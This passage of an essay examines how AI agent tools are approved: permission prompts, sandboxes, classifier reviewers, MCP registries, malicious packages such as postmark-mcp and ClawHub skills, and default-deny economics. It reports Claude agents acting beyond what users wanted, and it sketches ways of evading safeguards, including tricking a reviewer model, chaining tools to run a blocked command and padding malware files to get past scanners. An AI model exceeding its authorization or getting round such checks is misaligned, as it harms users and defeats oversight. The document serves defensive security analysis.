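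The prompts in that experiment explained in plain language what the assistant was about to do. There were only 18, and more than a third deserved a refusal, whereas a developer may see dozens of technical commands in a row that are all fine. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in actual products show a raw command on a single line. Such a prompt may tell the user very little. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` is approving whatever the script contains.

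That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Failures of user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt did not make the action's effect clear. In 80, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts a session.

Many users turn prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. A product that asks by default can therefore be close to default-allow in practice. A long record of approvals also doesn't show that a tool is safe, because repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues.

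### What earlier warnings did

Microsoft had this problem almost twenty years ago with Windows Vista, which asked users to approve changes to the system. *User Account Control*, a post by Fathi, the Microsoft executive responsible for the feature, reports that home users with administrator rights approved 89% of the prompts, and 91% after an update. In a lab study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they had seen a prompt, compared with 83% for a redesigned version.

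For Windows 7, Microsoft compared its full set of prompts with a reduced set. DeVaan reports in *Update on UAC* that people became irritated when they saw more than two prompts in a session. The group with the full set was almost four times as likely to have such sessions, but its malware infection rate was not meaningfully different.

The Vista prompts did have a large effect on software developers. Many programs had been requesting administrator rights they did not need, and each request now interrupted the customer. By August 2008, the number of programs and tasks that triggered prompts had fallen from 775,312 to 168,149. The prompts may have improved security more by making developers fix their programs than by helping users make decisions.

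Some warnings change what users do. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013), a study of more than 25 million browser warnings, found that people continued past only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. But they clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about problems with a site's secure connection, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70 of security alerts* (2013). The researchers thought either users were ignoring valid warnings or Chrome was showing too many invalid ones.

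Varying a prompt's appearance can also slow people's loss of attention to it. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) spent three weeks tracking how people responded to permission warnings on their phones. Temple University reports that by the end, nearly 80% of those whose warnings kept changing in appearance were still heeding them, compared with 55% of those who saw the same design each time.

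### Sandboxes and automatic reviewers

Makers of coding agents have tried to limit permission prompts to the few actions that need them. One method is to run the agent's commands in a sandbox and ask the user only when a command needs access outside it. *Claude Code sandboxing* reports that this cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing.

A second method is to have another model review the actions that remain. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the combined effect of the two methods with 10,000 actions by OpenAI's Codex inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewing model approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections, which left three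 interruptions instead of 720.

Anthropic's version, called auto mode, lets an agent read files and edit those in its own project without review. A language model classifier checks riskier actions, such as shell commands and calls to outside tools. It receives the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps.

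In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. An earlier version did less well on subtler cases, missing 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier usually missed these because it misjudged how much the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, does not authorize overwriting the project's history. The same version wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

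Fifty-two cases are too few for a precise error rate, and both companies warn against relying completely on their automatic reviewers. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. But the available tests suggest that the automatic reviewers are considerably better than the alternative for most users, which is a prompt they hardly read.

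These methods work best for shell commands, because the command often shows what it will do. With `clean_up_records`, the classifier has no more information than the employee. It can judge whether she asked for a cleanup, but not whether the code archives the rows or erases them. A sandbox on her computer doesn't help if the tool runs on somebody else's server. Automatic review can reduce the attention people must give to approvals, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence about the tool.

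### Rules set in advance

People seem reluctant to decide once what an agent may do, even though this could spare them repeated prompts. Yan asked 35 participants to set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "never" for 16.

These participants saw fewer prompts than those who approved every action, about 11 instead of 18, but they stopped only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They were asked about most of the actions that got through, and approved them. Yan recruited extra people for this group alone, so the comparison is not fully randomized. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered.

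An administrator can impose such a rule on everyone. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* gives customers a ready-made policy that blocks every MCP tool not marked read-only, including tools with no mark. The policy can cover one project or a whole organization. When an agent calls a blocked tool, it gets an error message, and the user is not asked to approve the call.

This policy is default-deny at the moment of the call. An unlabeled tool triggers it, just as it triggers the stricter host rule that Yao and colleagues modeled. If the tool is harmless, the host rule only makes the employee click to approve the call, whereas the policy stops her from using the tool until an administrator makes an exception. However, the policy also prevents her from approving a dangerous call out of habit, and it applies the same way however many calls she has made.

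The policy also covers tools that did not exist when the administrator wrote it. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* warns that a trusted server can silently add new tools, which an agent may then use without anyone's approval. Under the policy, such a tool stays blocked unless it is labeled read-only.

The rule is blunt, however, because it blocks every tool that writes data, from one that adds a calendar entry to one that empties a database, no matter how detailed the tool's label is. Google Cloud recommends the rule for protecting production resources, the live systems a business depends on, where an agent may often only need to read data. For the company with the customer database, it would block `clean_up_records` whether the tool archives records or deletes them.

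The policy also depends on accurate labels. A destructive tool falsely labeled read-only runs without the prompt that might have made someone suspicious. Google Cloud's guidance covers its own remote MCP servers, so its customers are mostly relying on a company that already holds their data. The same policy would give the security officer little protection from servers written by strangers, whose labels she has no reason to trust.

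## Open registries and reviewed directories

The security officer cannot read the code of every tool her colleagues might want, but a catalog's operator could check each tool once for thousands of companies. An open registry, such as the official MCP registry, lists a tool when its publisher asks, while the operator of a reviewed directory examines the tool first. Anthropic and OpenAI each run a reviewed directory for users of their own assistants.

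Neither kind of catalog controls what people can use. Anthropic explains that a user who has a server's web address can connect Claude to it whether or not the directory lists it. A tool that a directory refuses is therefore harder to find but still usable, whereas a company that fails to register a chemical under REACH may not sell it.

### A census of the official registry

For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected every entry in the official MCP registry in August 2026. The registry listed 21,643 servers, and Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of them. A program then searched the code for 31 patterns that suggest one of eight kinds of weakness. It reported at least one high-severity weakness in 11.1% of the servers.

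Pattern matching raises many false alarms, so Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand, 42 for each of seven kinds of weakness, and used the results to correct the total. For example, the program flagged 9.57% of servers for letting outsiders reach them without logging in. Of the 42 such findings checked, 30 were real, so the corrected share is 9.57% × 30/42, or 6.8%. For code that might let an attacker run commands, only 7 of 42 were real, which lowered the share from 1.06% to 0.18%. After these corrections, about 7.6% of servers had a high-severity weakness.

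The true share is probably higher, because the correction removes false alarms but does not add weaknesses the program missed. Kraishan also read 120 files in which the program had found nothing, and found a real problem in two of them. If those files were typical, about 4,000 of the other 244,000 unflagged files would also contain one, almost as many as the 4,719 findings the program reported. An estimate based on two cases is very rough, but it suggests that a scanner can miss many problems in total even if it misses few per file.

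Most of the weaknesses came from careless settings. The program found no tool descriptions containing hidden instructions to the model, an attack that researchers have often demonstrated, but it could recognize only obvious examples. Accurate labels would not reveal most of these weaknesses, since a server can describe all its tools correctly and still let strangers call them. Popularity is not much of a guide to safety, since the program reported a high-severity weakness in 7.5% of the tenth of servers with the most stars on GitHub.

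### Approvals that do not last

The registry keeps a history of each server's description, software packages and web addresses. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had a change in at least one of these. 40.6% had at least one silent change, in which the description or destination changed but the server's identifiers stayed the same. Many of these changes were only rewritten descriptions. Silent changes affected about 17% of the whole registry, because most servers had published just one version.

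A more serious silent change is a move to a different host computer, which 370 servers made while keeping their names. Kraishan believes that most of these moves were routine, but says that neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Takeovers are possible because many catalogs list only a link to code stored elsewhere. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes how an attacker can claim a link that the original owner has given up and so inherit the listing.

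The registry also has no tool definitions (a tool's name, description, inputs and labels) in any of its 72,606 version records. If the officer approves `clean_up_records` in January and the programmer changes its label in March, the registry has no record of either label. Her approval applies to a server's name, but the agent runs whatever that name leads to on the day of the call.

For a server that runs on the company's own machines, she can solve this by saving a digital fingerprint of the package she reviewed and blocking any copy that does not match. For a server that runs elsewhere, she can save the tool's definition and compare it before each use, but this won't reveal whether the programmer has replaced the code and left the definition unchanged. Kraishan recommends that the registry keep every version of a tool's definition and that users consent again when a server moves to another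 host. This would expose changes to the definition, but not to the code on a remote server.

An approval can go out of date quickly, since at least half of the servers that changed did so within a day. Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a reported high-severity weakness, probably because both are signs of hasty development. Catalog operators could use frequent silent changes as an easy way to choose which servers to review more closely.

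### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025 a developer published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public collection of JavaScript software. It let an agent send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Postmark had an official MCP server on GitHub but says it had not published it on npm, so an impostor could use the name. The developer copied the official code and, in version 1.0.16, added a single line that sent a hidden copy of every email to his own address.

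Koi Security, a company that sells protection against such packages, noticed that the package's behavior had changed and contacted the developer. He did not reply, but he deleted the package from npm. The deletion did not remove it from computers where it was already installed, and it could go on copying those users' email. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious software, dates from September 26, nine days after the malicious version appeared.

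The dates and download totals in The Hacker News (2025) suggest a smaller incident than the one Koi describes. Koi says the tool had earned its users' trust over 15 good versions and had 1,500 downloads a week. According to The Hacker News, the developer uploaded the package on September 15 and released the malicious version two days later, and the package was downloaded 1,643 times in all. Koi guessed that 300 organizations were using it, assuming that a fifth of one week's downloads were in active use and that each belonged to a different organization. It also guessed that these organizations were losing a combined 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. The actual number of stolen emails is unknown.

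A label would not have helped, because the tool still sent email as described, and MCP has no label for sending a copy to someone else. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong with version 1.0.15. But a company that had saved that version's fingerprint would not have run 1.0.16, and a catalog that required the developer to prove a connection to Postmark would not have listed the package.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

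ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI agent with broad access to its user's computer. It offers skills, packages of instructions and code that teach the agent new tasks. Skills are not MCP tools, but a marketplace must also choose whether to review them before listing them. In January 2026, ClawHub let anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old publish skills, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*.

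Criminals quickly took advantage of this. On February 1 Koi reported that it had reviewed all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* reports that all but six belonged to one campaign. A typical malicious skill posed as a cryptocurrency or productivity aid, with instructions to first install another program, which was data-stealing malware. By February 5 researchers had traced 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. Some packages had thousands of downloads and stayed online after the first removals. Nobody knows how many of those downloads led to a theft.

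OpenClaw responded in February by having VirusTotal, a malware-detection service, scan every skill. According to OpenClaw, the scan runs after a publisher uploads a skill. A language model summarizes what the code does, including whether it downloads other programs or reads sensitive data. ClawHub automatically approves skills judged benign, blocks downloads of those judged malicious, and keeps suspicious ones available with a warning. It repeats the scans daily. ClawHub still allows skills by default, but detection is much faster than before.

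Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub from February to May and found five harmful skills that the marketplace's scans had not blocked. Two used the January campaign's trick of falsely requiring users to install something first. Another hid its malware in a file with 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. Another company, JFrog, had exposed that skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. A default-deny rule would have kept it out even without a better scanner, because a file that nobody can scan would stay unlisted.

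A fourth skill gave financial advice based on a product list that it downloaded from the publisher's website each time. The publisher earned commissions through the links and could change the recommendations without changing the skill, so rescanning the skill's files would not have revealed the change. The fifth had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in a scheme to push up the price of a token.

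OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts, and in June ClawHub announced further screening with NVIDIA. The scans' failure rate cannot be calculated from these five misses because Unit 42 did not report how many harmful skills the scans had caught. OpenSourceMalware found that deleted skills remained in the marketplace's public copy on GitHub, which many people were downloading for their own use.

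### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

The two reviewed directories require more before listing a server. The table summarizes their rules for servers that run on the programmer's own computers and that both companies reach over the internet.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | Anyone on a paid plan | People and businesses whose identity OpenAI has verified |
| Proof of control over the server's domain | No | Yes |
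| Compulsory labels | Title, and either read-only or destructive | Read-only, destructive and open-world |
| Tests by the programmer | Must confirm having run every tool | Must supply eight test cases and a video |
| Tests by the directory | Automated scan for all, tests of each tool for some | Automated scan and a review team |
| Promised review time | None | None |

Anthropic's directory used to be more selective. In July 2025, Anthropic told programmers to fill out a form and said it would contact them if their server was a good fit. It now scans each submission automatically and, by default, lists it as a "Community" connector. Its staff test each tool only in a slower "Verified" review, for which Anthropic selects servers that seem especially useful. Anthropic says even a Verified label "isn't a security audit". Anthropic moved toward open listing while ClawHub was adding checks, and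 both now rely mainly on an automated scan.

OpenAI, which opened its directory to submissions in December 2025, puts more of the burden on the programmer. Its *Upload and submit your plugin* asks for five cases in which the tools should act and three in which they should not, such as a request to delete notes through a tool that only reads them. If the server requires a login, the programmer must also supply a test account with sample data, which lets OpenAI's team run the cases.

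Anthropic and OpenAI both reject servers over labels. In a spring 2026 document, Anthropic said missing labels were the most common problem, causing 30% of rejections. OpenAI also rejects servers whose labels do not seem to match what a tool does. One rejection notice, quoted in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, required the programmer to set each label explicitly to true or false and to justify it. Under that rule, a programmer would have to state whether `clean_up_records` is destructive to get it listed.

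The two directories define "destructive" differently, however. Anthropic wants the label on any tool that modifies or deletes data, which includes `clean_up_records` whether it archives the rows or erases them. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* reserves the label for irreversible outcomes, so it should be true if the tool erases the rows and false if it archives them. OpenAI's label shows what the company using the tool most needs to know, which is whether the change can be undone. But on a literal reading, a programmer whose tool archives rows would have to set the same field to true for one directory and false for the other.

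Anthropic also rejects any tool that reads or writes depending on its inputs. The programmer has to split it into separate tools. This removes one cause of uninformative labels, because each new tool can have a label that is true of every call. Anthropic does not accept servers that transfer money or use AI models to generate images, video or audio, whatever evidence the programmer offers. It also rejects descriptions that tell Claude how to behave instead of stating what the tool does.

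The common reasons for rejection that OpenAI lists are more mundane: reviewers could not connect to the server, a test case gave the wrong result, or the tool returned personal data that the privacy policy did not mention. These checks can show that a tool works and that its label is plausible. They are less effective against a dishonest programmer, who runs the server and could make it behave well during the review.

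### Changes after the review

According to Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing*, as of July 2026, a programmer with a server in Anthropic's directory can add or change tools without resubmitting anything, and there is "no scheduled re-review". Anthropic is stricter with plugins, which are packages of files that it can inspect. It scans each new version and keeps offering the old one until the new one passes.

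OpenAI used to freeze each plugin at the version it had reviewed. A reply to jbrodriguez in another thread on its forum, *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, explained that even changing a description required a new submission and review. This kept the approved version as reviewed, but a programmer who corrected one sentence had to wait for another review.

OpenAI has since replaced this with daily scans. Users can't access a newly added tool until it passes automated checks. If a programmer changes a tool's description, inputs or labels, ChatGPT keeps using the old definition until the new one passes. An unfinished check does not count as approval, so tool definitions are denied by default.

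The rule does not cover the tool's code. OpenAI keeps a copy of the tool's definition but not of the server, and it warns programmers that changes to a server take effect before any scan can find them. If the author of `clean_up_records` changes only its code, the next daily scan will find nothing to hold back. The line that the postmark-mcp developer added would also have passed, because it did not change the tool's definition.

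### How accurate automated screening is

Both directories and ClawHub depend on automated checks, and Kraishan found that the reliability of such checks varied widely with the kind of problem. When the program reported that a server did not fix the versions of the outside software it used, it was right 93% of the time, because this is visible in a single line. When it reported that an attacker might be able to run commands, it was right only 17% of the time, because this risk depends on how the rest of the code uses a piece of text. A catalog that rejected servers for possible command execution would wrongly reject about five for every one it caught. Kraishan suggests letting the reliable checks block a server and using the others only to trigger a closer analysis.

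Language models can do some of that closer analysis. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, combined a model with conventional code analysis to examine 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. The system produced 27,123 reports of possible security flaws, each with a sketch of an attack. The researchers tried 150 of these attacks, from a sample of 100 servers, in an isolated environment, and 124 (83%) worked.

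Almost a third of the reports involved a combination of tools on the same server. In one example, one tool runs commands but refuses dangerous ones, such as deleting files, and a second tool writes files. An attacker can have the agent use the second tool to write the forbidden command into a file, then use the first to run that file. A reviewer who tests each tool separately would approve both.

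An 83% success rate is good for this kind of analysis, but if it held for all 27,123 reports, about 4,700 of them would be false, and someone would have to check the reports to find them. The rate also doesn't measure how many flaws the system missed. Zha and colleagues assumed that the server was not malicious, so their results cover mistakes that an outsider can exploit, but not backdoors that a programmer plants.

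There is much less evidence on how much time and money reviews take. Computer time seems to be a small part, since Kraishan downloaded the whole registry's data in roughly eight hours. People's time is harder to reduce. Kraishan had to label 414 items by hand to measure the program's accuracy, and Zha and colleagues had to reproduce each attack themselves. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a cost per review in its rules, although both decline to promise a date or to speed up a review on request.

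### Catalog size and new tools

Open catalogs are far larger than reviewed ones. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) collected entries from 17 MCP marketplaces, which ranged in size from 199 to 137,327 entries. DirJournal counted 369 connectors in Anthropic's directory in June 2026. Two months later, the official registry had more than 50 times as many servers.

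Most of this difference probably does not come from reviewers keeping out useful tools. Marketplaces copy each other's listings, and the 368,754 valid listings that Tang and colleagues found came from only 124,267 separate projects. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) checked 17,630 entries in six marketplaces and found that fewer than half were valid. The rest included placeholders and abandoned prototypes. In Anthropic's directory, by contrast, a single connector from the automation company Zapier reaches more than 8,000 apps. Many programmers may also never have applied to the directory.

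The barriers to entry are mostly time and paperwork. Anthropic charges no listing fee, though a programmer needs a paid Claude plan to submit. At OpenAI, the wait may be a bigger barrier than the paperwork. Zullo, who co-founded a company in the MCP business, reported in *How to Submit an MCP App to ChatGPT* that OpenAI had accepted 150 apps in two weeks and had about 500 in the queue. At that rate, OpenAI would need almost seven weeks to accept them all, or less if it rejected some.

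No study has measured whether reviewed directories reduce innovation. Researchers would need to know how many programmers applied, gave up or never tried, and what their tools would have done. Catalog sizes do not show this, just as the number of notices sent to EPA could not show how many useful chemicals were lost.

Tang and colleagues sorted 1.3 million tools by function and found that 98.5% had at least one alternative that does the same job, which suggests that users could usually replace a tool that a directory refused. For example, if a directory refused one tool for sending Gmail messages, there would be 17 others. But almost a quarter of the 58,915 functions they identified had only one tool. A mistaken refusal would do the most damage for these functions, because agents would have no other tool to use.

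## What the cases show about when a default produces evidence

OpenAI requires programmers to state whether a tool is destructive before it lists the tool in its directory, while the official MCP registry has no such requirement. The argument for the stricter rule is the same for tools as for chemicals. The maker of a product knows more about it than anyone else, can test it most cheaply, and gains when people use it. The maker will therefore disclose what it knows if it would otherwise lose access to users.

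If all of this is true, default-deny produces evidence that default-allow would not. Otherwise, it may produce only paperwork, or drive the product off the market without anyone learning whether it was safe.

### What makers know

Makers often know more about their products than anyone else. For two decades, DuPont had data on PFOA that EPA lacked, and Eastman had unpublished animal studies of MCHM when the chemical spilled into the Elk River. The developer of `clean_up_records` can find out whether the tool archives rows or erases them by reading its code.

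But a maker who could easily learn about a product's risks may prefer not to. Sachs borrows the term "strategic ignorance" from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner to describe chemical companies under TSCA, which benefited from not knowing how toxic their products were. He argues that lawsuits probably made this worse. A company that tests its product creates a record that an injured person's lawyer can demand in court. If it runs no test, the injured person, who bears the burden of proof, may be unable to show what caused the illness. The PFOA lawsuits did produce evidence, but only after decades of exposure.

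Makers can also be ignorant without intending to be. ECHA often had to ask companies to clarify what their own substance was, and many of the false tool descriptions that Shi and colleagues found look like oversights. Rules therefore have to require makers to investigate, because requiring them only to report what they already know would miss a good deal.

### Who can test most cheaply

A maker can test a product once for all its users, who would otherwise each have to repeat the work. A regulator could also test once, but EPA's test rules were slow and expensive.

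However, the cost of a test matters mainly relative to sales, and small producers paid far more per tonne than large ones for a REACH registration. The maker's test is also the least credible, because the maker wants a particular result, so someone else has to check it.

Sachs concedes that this limits what shifting the burden can achieve. A government gatekeeper would often need staff with doctorates to review the companies' data, so a principle meant to take the burden off government could end up enlarging the bureaucracy. EPA developed a backlog of new chemicals when its duty to review them grew without an increase in staff.

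The operator of a catalog may be able to test agent tools at the lowest cost, because it can build a test environment once and use it for thousands of servers. That weakens the case for making the tool's maker, in particular, show that it is safe, but it doesn't weaken the case for sparing users that burden.

### What access is worth

A maker will pay for evidence only if access to users is worth more than the evidence costs. Drug regulation is the best example of this incentive working. Until 1962, US law treated an application for a new drug as approved unless the government objected, much as TSCA treated new chemicals until 2016. Since 1962, manufacturers have needed the Food and Drug Administration's approval, and they pay for clinical trials to get it. Sachs points out that the United States has nonetheless built the world's most innovative and profitable drug industry.

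The drug case shows that default-deny need not ruin an industry, but the rule may not work as well elsewhere, because a successful drug can earn enough to pay for years of trials and most products can't. When REACH required dossiers for specialty chemicals with low sales, some companies stopped selling them, so the requirement produced no data on those chemicals.

A programmer who gives his tool away is in a similar position. He will probably fill in a label if it takes a minute, but if a directory demands a $2,000 independent audit, he may leave the tool unlisted. A gatekeeper can therefore get more evidence when its approval is worth more to the maker. A demand that is reasonable for a payment company may produce no evidence from a volunteer.

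### What silence costs

In contract law, a default is the term that applies when the parties have not agreed on one. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in 1989 that courts should sometimes choose a default that the better-informed party dislikes, so that this party has to reveal information to get a different term. They called this a penalty default.

One of their examples is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken shaft to the engineers making a new one. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits, reasoning that he had not known a delay would stop the mill. Under this rule, a miller with a lot at stake has a reason to tell the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more.

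Default-deny works as a penalty default for toolmakers, meaning a rule that disadvantages them unless they disclose what they know. Blocking an unlabeled `clean_up_records` can be sensible even if most such tools are harmless, because its programmer can explain what it does more easily than anyone else.

Economists have a theory in which makers disclose information without any such rule. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom concludes that buyers will expect any product information a salesman withholds to be unfavorable.

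Suppose that five tools have a 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% chance of being safe, and that each tool's programmer can prove its figure at no cost. If all the programmers stay silent, the security officer can only assume the average, 50%. The programmers of the two best tools therefore gain by proving their figures. The remaining three tools average 30%, so the programmer of the 50% tool now gains by proving that figure too. That leaves an average of 20%, and the programmer of the 30% tool does the same. Only the programmer of the worst tool stays silent, so the officer can infer that this tool has a 10% chance of being safe.

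Real markets don't work like this, or TSCA would not have left EPA with so little data. One reason is that buyers can't tell whether a silent seller is hiding a bad result or has no result. Suppose that 20 of 100 tools erase data, and that every programmer who has tested his tool and found it harmless proves it. If all 100 have tested, the silent tools are exactly the 20 harmful ones. If only ten have tested, and two of those ten tools are harmful, 92 programmers stay silent. About 22% of their tools are harmful, hardly more than the 20% the officer would have assumed anyway. Strategic ignorance therefore lets a maker avoid a bad result and also gives buyers less reason to suspect his silence.

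The theory also requires buyers to notice when a maker stays silent and react to it. MCP's written default treats an unlabeled tool as possibly destructive, but few hosts act on it. Proof must be cheap too, or makers of fairly good products will stay silent along with makers of bad ones.

Finally, the seller in these models can withhold the truth but cannot lie. MCP labels and weak REACH waivers are only claims, and they could be false. A default-deny rule can penalize sellers for silence that buyers ignore, but it can't ensure that what sellers claim is true.

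In these cases, makers have generally supplied information when they would otherwise be denied access. Companies submitted dossiers on thousands of substances under REACH, and programmers have to label their tools to be listed in Anthropic's or OpenAI's directory. But makers tend to supply little more than the regulator or directory operator checks for. Companies filled REACH dossiers with waivers that passed the completeness check, and American companies still send EPA few test results for new chemicals.

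Whether a default produces evidence also depends on who bears the burden of a missing label. If a host asks the user about every unlabeled tool, the user has to answer the prompts, and the tool's developer may never hear about them. Windows Vista's prompts changed developers' behavior because they annoyed the developers' own customers.

### The risks of precaution

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts that governments should sometimes act before the evidence is complete. He objects to a stronger principle, which he takes to require regulating any possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. In his view, it "leads in no direction at all", because regulation creates risks too.

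Most of Sunstein's examples are of precautions that lose a benefit or replace one danger with another. Slow drug approval protects some patients from bad medicines but denies others good ones. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. A strict limit on arsenic in tap water may make the water so expensive that people dig private wells, which can be more contaminated. Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook part of the problem. They feel a loss more than a gain they never received, and they worry about dangers that come easily to mind.

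Sachs replies that Sunstein defines the principle so broadly that it is easy to attack. Sachs's own version covers only serious threats. He adds that lawmakers accept tradeoffs between risks all the time. Every US state requires doctors to have a license, although this leaves fewer doctors in places that already have too few. The Stockholm Convention bans the insecticide DDT but lets countries register to use it against mosquitoes that carry malaria.

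Sachs also argues, in response to the objection, that regulators probably could not estimate how many households would switch to private wells, how polluted those wells would be, or how the water would affect people's health. An agency that must quantify every such possibility before it acts may never act, and Sachs regards EPA's failure to ban asbestos as an example.

Sachs's argument about paralysis is stronger than Sunstein's. But his examples work because lawmakers knew about the risk of restricting a product and allowed for it. Sunstein's criticism is fair when officials don't look for that risk. For example, EPA banned asbestos without estimating how many people might die in cars with brakes made without it.

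Part of the dispute is about what kind of principle precaution is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that writers have interpreted it as a rule for making decisions, a principle about knowledge, and a procedure. Sunstein mainly attacks a decision rule, while much of what Sachs defends is a procedure in which the maker has to provide evidence before anyone decides. One can adopt the procedure and then weigh the risks on both sides, as Sunstein wants. Sunstein himself says that everything depends on what the party with the burden of proof has to show.

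Sachs would leave some risks, such as chainsaws and skydiving, to lawsuits and insurance rather than apply the procedure everywhere. He asks whether the people at risk have consented and whether the maker could pay for the damage. By those tests, `clean_up_records` is a fair candidate for default-deny, because the customers in the database never agreed to the risk and a lone programmer could hardly compensate the company for the loss.

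### When to allow a tool and when to block it

A simple calculation can take account of the risks on both sides. Let *p* be the probability that a tool is harmful, *L* the loss from allowing it if it is, and *B* the benefit lost by blocking it if it is safe. Allowing the tool costs *pL* on average and gains (1 − *p*)*B*. The officer should therefore allow it when

*pL* < (1 − *p*)*B*.

Solving for *p* gives a threshold of *B*/(*B* + *L*). She should allow the tool if *p* is below this threshold and block it if *p* is above.

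The table applies the rule to `clean_up_records` and to a read-only tool that searches the company's documents. All the inputs are assumptions. The benefit is the staff time saved in a year. The search tool causes harm if it leaks some queries, and `clean_up_records` causes harm if it erases rows the company needs.

| | Search tool | `clean_up_records` |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm, *p* | 2% | 20% |
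| Benefit if safe, *B* | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Loss if harmful, *L* | $4,000 | $99,000 |
| Threshold, *B*/(*B* + *L*) | 20% | 1% |
| Average loss from allowing it, *pL* | $80 | $19,800 |
| Average benefit from allowing it, (1 − *p*)*B* | $980 | $800 |
| Decision without more evidence | Allow | Block |

The officer doesn't need to know *p* exactly. She can allow the search tool unless she has fairly strong grounds for suspicion, but she would have to be 99% sure that `clean_up_records` is harmless before allowing it. A single default would therefore be wrong for one of the two tools.

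The calculation should also include Sunstein's substitute risks. If blocking the tool means an employee deletes records by hand, with a 1% chance of causing the same $99,000 loss, a safe tool saves the company another $990 on average, which raises the threshold for `clean_up_records` to about 2%. This doesn't change the decision here, but it could for a tool closer to the threshold.

The rule also treats a small chance of a large loss as equal to its average cost. In Sunstein's example, most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, even though the average loss from the gamble is slightly smaller, at $19.80. A company that could not survive the loss of its customer list should likewise use a larger *L* than the replacement cost of the data.

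### Adding a test and a label

So far the calculation takes *p* as given. Sachs's main point is that it isn't, because the law affects how much evidence companies produce.

Suppose the officer can test `clean_up_records` by running it on a copy of the database, at a cost *c* of $300, and that the test is always right. She would otherwise block the tool and gain nothing. The test has an 80% chance of showing that the tool is harmless, which would let her use it and gain $1,000, so she is $500 ahead on average after paying for the test. Testing the search tool would save her only the average loss of $80, which is less than the $300 cost. In general, a perfect test is worth buying if *c* is less than both *pL* and (1 − *p*)*B*.

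Now suppose the test costs $1,000. No company would buy it, because the average gain to each company is only $800. If a thousand companies are in the same position, they all block the tool and together give up an expected benefit of $800,000 for lack of one $1,000 test. Someone could avoid this waste by testing once for all of them. That could be the programmer or the operator of a catalog, and this calculation gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

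The officer might instead rely on a label stating that the tool's changes can be undone. Suppose that, of 100 such tools, all 80 that archive rows have this label, and so do 2 of the 20 that erase rows. Then 2 of the 82 labeled tools erase data, so the label cuts the risk from 20% to 2.4%. That is above the 1% threshold, so she should still block the tool or test it. The label would be enough only if fewer than about 4% of the tools that erase data had it.

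Tests can also be wrong. Suppose the test passes every tool that archives rows, but also one in twenty of those that erase them. Of 100 unlabeled tools, 81 would pass, and one of those would erase data. That is a risk of 1.2%, still slightly too high. If the officer accepts only tools that have the label and also pass the test, the risk falls to about 0.1%. This is well below the threshold, so she can allow the tool, although neither the label nor the test would have been enough alone.

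This works only if the label and the test fail for unrelated reasons. A dishonest programmer can write a false label and also make the tool behave well whenever it runs on a small copy of a database. In that case, the test adds much less evidence than a reader would infer from the figures.

### Safety cases for AI models

Several writers want AI developers to bear the burden of proof. Their proposals concern whole models and dangers to society, so little in them applies directly to a tool that edits a database, but the argument for them is much the same.

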